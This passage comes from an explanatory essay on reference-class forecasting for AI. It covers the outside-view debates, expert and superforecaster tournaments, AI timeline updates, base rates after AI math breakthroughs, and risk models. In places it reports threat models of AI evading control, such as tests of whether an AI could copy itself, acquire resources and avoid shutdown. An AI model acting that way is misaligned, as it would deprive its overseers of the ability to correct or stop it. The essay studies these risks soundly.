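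In one real example, the speed at which a single processor could carry out instructions rose for decades, even as the underlying hardware changed. Muehlhauser notes in *Model Combination and Adjustment* that this trend broke down in 2004 because chips were using too much energy and giving off too much heat, and he presents the breakdown as a success for the inside view. According to a more cautious comment on his post, a researcher who checked old industry roadmaps found that engineers had identified the obstacles well in advance, with accurate dates. But the editions from 2001 to 2005 still set speed targets that proved far too high. Knowing the mechanism helped the engineers see what could stop the trend, but apparently did not make them confident that it would stop.

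Yudkowsky's second complaint was that everyone who takes an outside view seems to choose a different reference class. One blogger had put belief in an AI singularity among "beliefs in coming of a new world", which he said had a success rate of 0%. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the past growth of computing power, and Hanson used his economic transitions. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would pick the origin of life and the arrival of human designers, and conclude that people who expect small changes will look foolish. Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterward that AI belonged in their class.

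The 0% class has the same flaw as the old failed predictions of human-level AI, since every belief that a new world is coming counts as a failure until one arrives. Yudkowsky's alternative has only two members, and he did not put much trust in it himself. He preferred to argue about causes because people who find different classes "obvious" have no agreed way to continue, but they can look for evidence on each step of a mechanism they disagree about.

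Yudkowsky gave his fullest account of that approach in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which borrows an argument the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. For years, inflation and unemployment had tended to move in opposite directions, but the pattern depended on what employers and workers expected the central bank to do. When the bank changed its policy, their expectations changed and the pattern failed. Yudkowsky thought that growth in computing power likewise depended on the speed of human engineers. Suppose they double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the engineers themselves ran on those computers, the next doubling would take nine months, the one after that four and a half, and all the doublings together would never take more than 36 months. He did not believe this as a numerical forecast, but he thought it showed that the historical trend would not hold once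 machines did the research.

Yudkowsky also objected that forecasts like Hanson's are more precise than the evidence permits. The three speedups in the table support this objection. Their geometric mean is about 131-fold, which implies a doubling time of six weeks. But if speedups vary as much as these three did, and their logarithms follow a bell curve, the 95% range for the next doubling time runs from less than a day to more than five years. Yudkowsky conceded that causal models are also hard to fit to limited data, and that his own supported only vague predictions.

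### Hanson's defense

Hanson denied ever trying to end the discussion with a single projection. In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2010 post, he described inside and outside views as two ends of a continuum. He cared whether other people had already tested the concepts a forecaster uses.

Hanson used a hammer to illustrate that a resemblance that is superficial for one purpose can matter for another. Someone deciding whether to carry it in a tool kit needs to know its weight and volume, while someone deciding whether to hang it on a wall cares about its color and texture. Yudkowsky therefore could not dismiss a comparison just by calling it a surface analogy. Hanson wanted to use the categories that economists had developed for studying growth and innovation, because they had tried them on many real cases. He argued that new concepts are easy to invent and that a distant future is the worst place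 to try them out, because nobody can check whether they work.

Yudkowsky answered that economists had tested those categories only on human economies, and that the dispute was over whether they would apply to machine minds. He also thought that calling farming, industry and self-improving AI all "singularities" assumed most of what Hanson needed to prove.

In 2013 Hanson restated his position more modestly, calling the past transitions a "useful, if weak" guide to how often growth suddenly speeds up and who gains from it. He granted that AI's ability to redesign itself would be a new factor, but he thought one more factor was unlikely to cause another jump in growth. Many dozens of factors had affected growth over the past few million years, and growth had suddenly and lastingly accelerated only three times. The gains had also been spread more equally with each transition, which he took as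 evidence against a single project taking over the world.

This is a better argument than the forecast of doubling times because it has a denominator, but nobody has listed the factors. If there were 60, the rate would be 5%. If a historian counted only changes as large as the invention of writing, there might be 15, and the rate would be 20%. An independent list of major changes in how people produce and share knowledge would help settle this, although Yudkowsky would still object that self-improvement does not belong on it. Muehlhauser's proposal to combine several classes doesn't remove that objection, since someone still has to decide how to weight each class.

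### Kokotajlo's proposal to drop the term

By 2021 people were using "outside view" for much more than reference classes. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2019 review of the forecasting tournaments had recommended using the outside view more, now thought that the term was doing more harm than good. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), he listed what he remembered people calling an outside view in hundreds of conversations:

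- calculating how often similar events had happened in similar situations
- extending a trend
- averaging the results of several methods
- correcting for a suspected bias
- deferring to experts, markets or conventional wisdom
- doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction
- starting from a low probability, even one based only on intuition

Kokotajlo's list of things people call "inside view" was just as mixed. It included having any model at all, relying on one's own expertise and deferring to a few trusted people. Researcher Ajeya Cotra's well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both lists. Kokotajlo had the impression that only about 20% of people who said "outside view" were using a reference class.

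He worried that people trusted the other methods because of its good reputation. A forecaster might suspect that their colleagues expect advanced AI too soon, and add ten years to their own estimate "on the outside view". The forecaster has chosen the ten years by intuition and may have ignored biases in the other direction. The planning research doesn't support this kind of adjustment, because in that research the past cases determine the size of the correction.

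Kokotajlo recommended naming the method used instead of calling it an "outside view", with phrases such as "I'm deferring to the markets" or "my experience with X suggests". He also distinguished reference classes from analogies, which have fewer cases and looser similarities. By that standard, Davidson's conjectures form a reference class, while Hanson's three speedups are closer to an analogy.

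Two later reviewers of the post wanted to keep the term. One said that remembering to take an outside view had often improved their judgment, and that misuse is a poor reason to drop a word, since people also misuse "truth" and "entropy". This reviewer would have advised people to pause and consider what they mean, and thought the slogan "taboo the outside view" had made some conversations worse. Kokotajlo called the milder advice "very sensible" but stood by the original. Other people had told him the slogan helped, and he suggested polling the community about it.

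The second reviewer agreed that calling Hanson's growth model an outside view had made it sound stronger than it was. The reviewer still found it useful to distinguish between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms, without implying that science favors either.

That broad distinction helps to describe an argument but is little help in judging its reliability, because the experiments with students and the data on construction costs concern forecasts from similar past cases, not every kind of pattern. Readers can judge a forecast more easily if the forecaster describes its basis as "three speedups, chosen by one economist" rather than "the outside view".

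### Is there a reference class for extinction by AI?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, go further than Yudkowsky. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that governments should not act on any estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, whether it comes from past cases, theory or judgment.

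Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no event has a single correct reference class, but they consider the problem worse for some events than others. For car insurance, different sets of past drivers might change an estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. A country leaving the eurozone is harder to match with past cases, but a forecaster could still compare it with other withdrawals from international agreements. For extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

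Theory can sometimes replace a reference class. No asteroid impact has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often larger ones occur. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for AI, because the outcome depends on technological progress and on how governments and companies respond.

Forecasts of AI risk that rest on personal judgment vary widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants spent months trying to persuade each other. At the end, the median AI expert still gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The middle half of the experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%.

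Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a track record cannot show whom to trust. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better Brier score. This number is so large partly because they give the two forecasters different questions, which adds a lot of luck. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough. The objection still holds, because even that is far more than anyone could answer.

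Doom Debates' podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief. But their objection is that these particular estimates are too poorly supported to justify restricting what people may do, not that probabilities for unique events are meaningless.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a harder objection, asking how they can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk if the forecasts are so unreliable. They argue that people who want to restrict freedom bear the burden of proof. This could justify leaving AI unrestricted while the evidence is poor, but it can't show that restrictions would make extinction more likely, which is also a forecast and needs its own evidence.

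### AI as a normal technology

A year later, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compared AI to electricity and the internet. They used "normal" to reject the idea of AI as "a separate species", a highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent being, not to suggest that AI is unimportant. They presented their thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation for how to treat it.

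Comparing AI with electricity and the internet is consistent with the 2024 essay if the comparison is about how quickly people adopt a technology and reorganize their work around it. The two positions appear to conflict because electricity and the internet look like a reference class in which nothing has ever caused human extinction. But Hanson's hammer shows that two things can be alike for one purpose and not for another, and the essay rejected only numerical estimates of extinction risk, while allowing for qualitative lessons from earlier breakthroughs.

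The safe history of electricity is not evidence that people will keep control of AI, because AI might pursue a goal of its own and electricity never could. To show that people will keep control, Narayanan and Kapoor need a separate argument based on how AI systems and institutions work. That argument is an inside view, and readers should judge it as one.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, rejects the word "normal" because AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, expects people to misread the label but considers this useful because it leads them to ask what Narayanan and Kapoor mean. They published a companion guide in September 2025 and, according to *AI as Normal Technology*, are expanding the essay into a book.

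### How much of the disagreement comes from the class?

The Forecasting Research Institute followed its tournament with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Its report, "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk" (2024), describes 22 participants, 11 concerned about the danger from AI and 11 skeptical of it. The concerned participants were all experts in the field, while most of the skeptics were superforecasters. The two groups read and discussed each other's arguments, then looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers might change their minds.

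| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity would never recover. The second row also covers less extreme outcomes, such as a large fall in population or very low well-being.

Neither group moved much toward the other. One of the best questions they found was whether independent testers would discover, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20.

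The groups started from different comparisons. The skeptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, so extinction within a century is unlikely. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been disastrous for others, as when humans spread across the continents and many large mammals died out.

A weighted average shows how strongly each group must have favored its own comparison. A skeptic who thought the concerned group's view had a 10% chance of being right, and that this view implied a 20% risk, would forecast at least 2%. To arrive at 0.12%, the skeptic can give that view a weight of at most 0.6%. The concerned group could give the skeptics' view half the weight and still arrive at about 10%. With estimates this far apart, the weights matter much more than any adjustment within either reference class.

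The second row of the table is consistent with this explanation. If the skeptics mainly believe that change is slow, their forecasts should be higher for a longer period, and they are. But the outcome in that row is also much broader, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of more time from the effect of a broader definition.

The study also cannot measure what share of the gap comes from the choice of class. The institute selected people who disagreed strongly, and it did not control which comparison they used. Superforecasters learn to begin with base rates, and people who already fear AI may be drawn to extinct mammals because the example supports their view. The participants may also have differed about how hard it is to control an AI, or how well governments would respond. To separate these causes, researchers could recruit people without strong views, randomly assign each person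 one of the two comparisons as a starting point, and show everyone the same evidence about AI. Any lasting difference between the groups' average forecasts, beyond what chance would produce, would come from the class.

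## What these methods imply for AI forecasts

Arguments about the future of AI often treat three questions as one: when AI will reach some level of ability, whether its progress will jump, and whether it will cause a catastrophe. Each question requires its own set of past cases. The most useful cases for the first are earlier gains on the same measure and earlier forecasts of those gains. The second requires technologies with long records of measured progress. The third requires records of harm and of the exposure that produced it.

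### Forecasts of when abilities arrive

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which experts and superforecasters ended far apart on the risk of extinction, also asked about the near future. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known by mid-2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of four AI questions.

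| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four misses are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed all four. The superforecasters' probabilities would imply a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four outcomes only if the questions were independent. The participants underestimated progress in language models but overestimated it in machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Those machines removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster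 had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

More recent forecasts made the same mistake about AI. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He had expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems with known answers, and 97% in 2030. Models reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, on November 20, 2026.

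Todd found that superforecasters and the public were the furthest behind, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. But most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now. So a good record on one kind of question is weak evidence of accuracy on another. The Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-term risks.

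The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey's definition of AGI requires a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

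People who quote 2050 often leave out the condition attached to it. Multiplying the two figures gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and the experts' odds do not reach 50% until the late 2050s. The panel also seems to have underestimated the pace of progress on a nearer-term question. Its median forecast was that, by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. On May 8, before the survey closed, the research group METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes on this measure for a model from Anthropic.

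The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, expects something far sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company with this technology would rather keep only its AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

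Differences in definition can produce large gaps between forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. But definitions do not explain the gap between the panel and the AI Futures forecasters. The AI Futures forecasters give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is at least as demanding as the panel's definition. The panel's figures imply only about a 20% chance by 2039. Timing may explain some of the difference, since the panel answered six months before the evidence that most influenced the AI Futures forecasters.

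### Why the forecasts were too slow

Forecasters can go wrong by choosing a poor reference class, by ignoring a trend, or for unrelated reasons. The tournament gives some support to the idea that they ignored trends, because individual forecasters did no better across all 38 questions than a formula that extended the current trend. But they also did no better than a formula that assumed no change, which would have failed badly on the AI questions. The Institute attributes the success of the two formulas partly to quantities that changed slowly and to unlikely events that did not occur.

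Todd's explanation of his own errors is more useful because it describes what he was thinking. In early 2025 he could see an older trend and a faster one that began in 2024, and he did not know whether progress would fall back to the older rate. This was a choice between a broad reference class (all years of AI progress) and a narrow one (the years since 2024). Many of his forecasts landed halfway between the two trends, but progress stayed on the faster one. He also made an arithmetical mistake that a better reference class would not have corrected. He had not fully appreciated that when scores rise steadily on a logarithmic scale, a move from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%.

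The AI Futures forecasters fitted a causal model to recent data, rather than relying on a distant reference class, and revised it often. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because new models had stayed on the fast trend. The group's forecasts hardly changed in August. Then METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the increase. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would have raised it to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times the old pace. Even the most aggressive version of the August model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

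The group has also overestimated the pace of AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Their forecasts were too fast in one year and too slow in the next, so a fixed correction that assumes AI forecasts are too slow would have made the first one worse.

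The November update combines several methods. Extrapolating the recent improvement in AI's research judgment gives July or September 2027, and extrapolating the speed-up that workers say they get from AI gives mid-2028. The causal model gives February 2027 when the forecasters keep only the runs that match METR's estimate. None of these methods uses a reference class in the original sense. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because several use data from Anthropic and would all be wrong if its recent progress proved unusual or METR had overestimated it.

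Nobody recorded which past cases most of the forecasters in these studies had in mind. A superforecaster who gave the Olympiad result a 2% chance could have been thinking of earlier mathematics software, of failed predictions about AI, or of nothing in particular. Researchers can still work out what extending the trend in AI progress would have predicted on the day of each forecast. If that prediction was close to the outcome and the forecaster's was not, the forecaster must have given the trend little weight. If both missed, extending the trend would not have been enough to produce an accurate forecast. Neither result shows which reference class the forecaster used, so organizers of future tournaments should ask forecasters for their reference class before asking for a probability.

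The Institute does something similar when it asks its panel to compare AI's impact by 2040 with that of earlier technologies. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the share of experts who thought AI was most likely to be a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters changed from "technology of the decade", comparable to credit cards, to "technology of the century". Once enough of the panel's forecasts resolve, the Institute could check whether people who chose one comparison were more accurate than those who chose another.

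### When a reference class expires

A rate from past cases is useful only while the process that produced the outcomes stays roughly the same. AI Impacts' list of conjectures gave a rate of about 1 in 170 a year, and people had done nearly all of the work. That changed within months in 2026. An OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős in May (Fortune, 2026), and in July an Anthropic employee announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude. Quanta Magazine writes that many mathematicians describe these and later results as a phase transition.

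To test whether an old rate still holds, a forecaster can take a list of open cases compiled before the suspected change and calculate how many events to expect at that rate. With *n* open cases, a yearly rate *r* and *t* years, the expected number is *nrt*. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) uses such lists, including David Hilbert's problems from 1900 and a list of 100 by the mathematician Ben Green. From January to mid-August 2026, AI helped solve three of the listed problems, one of them only in part. METR calls this a crude metric, and three events are too few to measure a rate well.

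The October results are much stronger evidence. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published papers on 372 of them, with full solutions to about 234 (63% of the 372). At the old rate, mathematicians would solve about 24 of 4,000 conjectures in a year, so the release contained roughly ten years' worth. Luck can't plausibly explain that, but a difference between the lists could explain part of it, because OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems and they may be easier than conjectures famous enough for Wikipedia. The paper also counts 90 results from a list of the "top 500" open problems, which would be about 31 years' worth, though AI systems rather than mathematicians ranked that list.

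The new rate needs a different measure of exposure. For human mathematicians, AI Impacts counted the years each conjecture stayed open. An AI can attempt thousands of problems in a week, so the number of attempts and the computing budget matter more than the time elapsed. The October figures imply a success rate of about 6% per problem, at an average of three hours of computing for each published result. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, warn that most announcements report successes without saying how many problems the AI tried. They fixed a list of 68 open Erdős problems, chosen for interest and difficulty, and gave five AI systems $300 for each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%) and the others solved none. That rate was for earlier models on a harder list, and it too may soon be out of date.

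Old cases can keep some influence without counting fully. If *s*₁ events occurred in *T*₁ years before the change and *s*₂ in *T*₂ years after it, a forecaster can give each old year a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

rate = (*s*₂ + *ws*₁)/(*T*₂ + *wT*₁)

Suppose a list of conjectures had 10 solutions in 1,700 conjecture-years before 2026, and 9 in 100 conjecture-years during 2026. Weighting all conjecture-years equally gives a rate of 1.1% a year. Giving those before 2026 a weight of 0.1 raises the rate to 3.7%, and dropping them raises it to 9%. A low weight makes sense here because the solvers have changed. But even the 9% rate may not last, since AI probably solved the easiest problems first and has already failed to solve the rest.

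A forecaster who declares a reference class expired should be able to name what changed and date it from something other than the results, such as the release of a new model. Otherwise, it is too easy to discard a class because it gives an unwelcome answer. Someone who tries many dates for a break will probably find one by chance. The conclusion should also hold up under other ways of analyzing the data. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports METR's main estimate that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave 1.1 to 2.9. All of these figures indicate faster progress, but the lowest indicates only a very small speedup.

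Progress can speed up without jumping. In METR's data, the combined score had been rising by about 15 points a year and then rose by about 29. After one year at the new rate, progress is 29/15 − 1, or 0.9 years, ahead of the old trend. AI Impacts required at least ten years, so it would not count this as a discontinuity. The October mathematics release just about reaches that minimum by the calculation above. A steady rise in general ability can therefore produce a jump in a particular result once the AI becomes good enough to achieve it, as when airplanes first became able to cross the Atlantic.

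Davidson used the 1 in 170 figure for the least informative of his reference classes for AGI. He wanted to know how long human researchers take to reach difficult goals, so it would be a mistake to replace that figure with the 2026 rate, which measures what AI can already do.

### Classes for an AI catastrophe

No one has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, so people borrow cases from elsewhere. The table shows the chance of human extinction by 2100 implied by each of four borrowed classes, using the methods and figures from earlier sections. The last two classes contain no extinctions, so their estimates use the Jeffreys version of Laplace's rule.

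| Class | Record | Implied chance |
|---|---|---|
| Mammal species | 1.8 extinctions per million species-years | 0.013% |
| Large mammals in North America after humans arrived | About 70% of genera lost | 4% or 70%, depending on exposure |
| Nuclear weapons and genetic engineering | None in 134 technology-years | 20% |
| Alarms on Green and Armstrong's list | None in 26 | 2% |

The highest figure is more than 5,000 times the lowest. The mammal rate is based on the most data, but it mostly describes species that faced climate change, disease and ordinary competitors. Those who fear AI would say this reference class leaves out the threat they are worried about, the arrival of a more capable rival.

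The second class includes such a rival, and its result depends on how we count exposure to humans. Treating their arrival as a single event gives a 70% extinction rate among the genera. Spreading the losses over about 2,000 years at a constant rate gives each genus only a 4% chance of extinction over 74 years. An AI might act much faster than Stone Age hunters, which would favor the higher figure. But the climate was also changing when the mammals disappeared, and Africa, where large animals had lived alongside humans for much longer, lost only about a fifth of its genera. People also design AI systems, and can test them and decide not to release them, whereas the mammals had no such control over the hunters.

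The two technologies in the third row look alarming only because the record is short. It contains no extinctions, so nearly all of the 20% comes from the starting assumption, and Laplace's original rule would give 36%. Choosing two technologies by hand also breaks the rule about independent lists. Adding every other modern technology would lower the figure sharply, but most of them, such as the refrigerator, could never have caused human extinction.

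The record of past doom predictions is the most misleading, because no one would be left to record a warning of extinction that came true. Most of the 26 alarms also predicted something much less severe than extinction. The fourth row can show that people often sound alarms, but forecasters need to examine the evidence behind a particular warning before discounting it.

An average of the four rates would depend mostly on the weight given to the two highest. It is more honest to report that these classes are consistent with both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%, and that the disagreement depends on whether AI will act as an independent rival and whether people will be able to stop it. Past cases may be more informative about parts of these questions, such as how often companies have withdrawn a profitable product after finding that it was dangerous.

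### Incident counts and risk models

Smaller harms are frequent enough to count. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, gathers reports of harm or near-harm from AI systems, largely from the news. Like the lists of laboratory infections, it gives a lower bound on the number of events and no denominator. The number of recorded incidents is roughly

use × harm per use × share reported

If AI use doubles and journalists become twice as likely to report each incident, the count of reported incidents quadruples even though AI is no more dangerous per use. Reporters also cover some harms more than others. A driverless car crash is public within hours, while a person refused a loan by a faulty program may never learn that a program was involved.

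METR's review of AI and discovery contains a similar warning from computer security. Databases of known software flaws are growing considerably faster than databases of flaws that attackers have actually exploited, so using the first to measure danger would overstate how quickly attacks are growing. To estimate the rate of serious harm from AI, a forecaster should likewise count events that meet a fixed threshold of harm, such as a death, and divide by a measure of use, such as miles driven or patients treated.

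SaferAI, a research organization, starts from harm without AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack.
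3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who use little or no AI.
4. Choose measurable indicators, such as scores on a hacking benchmark.
5. Ask experts how far a given score would raise each quantity.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation to get a distribution of total damage.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 groups each attempt five attacks a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs its victims $10 million. The baseline loss is 200 × 5 × 0.02 × $10 million, or $200 million a year. If AI doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the loss rises to $600 million. Forecasters can use the model to debate each change separately and to see how two smaller increases multiply to triple the loss.

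Reference classes are used in the third step, where past attacks can supply a base rate. This works best for computer crime, which is common. For most other risks, Murray and colleagues rely on structured expert judgment because there is little data on harm that AI has caused. The lack of data also makes the models hard to check. The one partial exception they mention is that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the rate of such attacks. The baseline will also become harder to update, because once nearly all attackers use AI, new data will no longer show what attackers do without it. The estimate will then depend on increasingly old data.

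Forecasters who divide a risk into steps may also miss some of the ways a system can fail, as early nuclear assessments missed some of the ways reactors later failed. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can specify most failures in advance, but that developers of general-purpose AI cannot. Aviation also shows how much evidence a strict target requires. US rules require the rate of catastrophic equipment failures to be below one in a billion flight hours, which Murray and colleagues convert to one in about 114,000 aircraft-years. By the rule of three, confirming that rate from experience alone would take about 342,000 aircraft-years without a failure.

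### A forecast from start to finish

A forecaster might ask whether an AI system will cause a single accident that kills at least 100 people between 2027 and 2036, assuming that none has done so by the end of 2026. Deliberate attacks do not count. An official inquiry must name the AI as a main cause, which could delay the answer by some years.

The forecaster can use as a sampling frame the list of the 20 greatest engineering achievements of the twentieth century, which the US National Academy of Engineering published in 2000 for reasons unrelated to accidents. For each technology on the list, the forecaster looks for the first accident of this size within 50 years of first practical use. A quick pass through the list yields seven candidates.

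| Technology and first use | Accident | Years | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrification, 1882 | Chicago theater fire, 1903, started by an arc light | 21 | Clear |
| Imaging, 1895 | Cleveland Clinic fire, 1929, fed by stored X-ray film | 34 | Clear |
| Petroleum, 1859 | Pennsylvania opera house fire, 1908, started by a kerosene lamp | 49 | Clear |
| Airplane, 1903 | Crash of a US military transport in Japan, 1953 | 50 | Clear |
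| Spacecraft, 1957 | Explosion at a Soviet launch site, 1960 | 3 | Unclear: it was a missile, and the death toll is disputed |
| Computers, 1945 | Airliner crash in Antarctica, 1979, after staff changed a route in a computer without telling the crew | 34 | Unclear: human error |
| Nuclear technologies, 1942 | Chernobyl, 1986 | 44 | Unclear: depends on counting later deaths |

The other 13 have no obvious case, but some may have one that is easy to miss. Few people would think of X-ray film as a cause of mass death, so the forecaster should research several of the 13, chosen at random, before trusting the count. A list of achievements also leaves out technologies that people abandoned after disasters, such as the passenger airship. Both problems would make the rate too low.

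The four technologies with clear accidents had a combined 154 years of exposure before those accidents, and the other 16 technologies add 50 years each, for a total of 954. The Jeffreys estimate is 4.5/954, or 0.47% a year, which is 4.6% over ten years. A narrower class contains only the five information technologies: electronics, radio and television, computers, the telephone and the internet. The forecaster calculates each rate with and without the unclear cases.

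| Class | Clear cases only | With unclear cases |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 technologies | 4.6% | 8.1% |
| Five information technologies | 2.0% | 6.2% |
| Average | 3.3% | 7.2% |

Under the sample protocol, the forecaster may average the two classes' rates because neither is more than three times the other, which gives a range of 3% to 7%. The classes overlap, so the similarity of their rates adds little confidence. Sampling error alone gives the 4.6% estimate a 95% interval of about 1% to 10%.

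Dropping water supply and highways, which are far older than the twentieth century, raises the figure only from 4.6% to 5.1%. The age of AI matters more. None of the four clear accidents happened in a technology's first 20 years, and using only those years gives about 1% per decade. That rate suits a forecaster who dates practical AI from the 2010s. Dating AI from 1956 would instead require the accident record of technologies after their first 50 years.

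The last step is to adjust for how AI differs from the rest of the class. It has spread faster than electricity or aircraft did, and companies can put the same model into many hospitals, vehicles and power systems at once, so a single fault could affect all of them. But regulators are also stricter today than they were in 1903. If the forecaster judges that each year of AI use carries three times the exposure of a typical year in the class, the estimate rises from 3% to 7% to about 10% to 20%. Because the factor of three is a judgment and doesn't come from past cases, the forecaster should publish both ranges and explain the difference.
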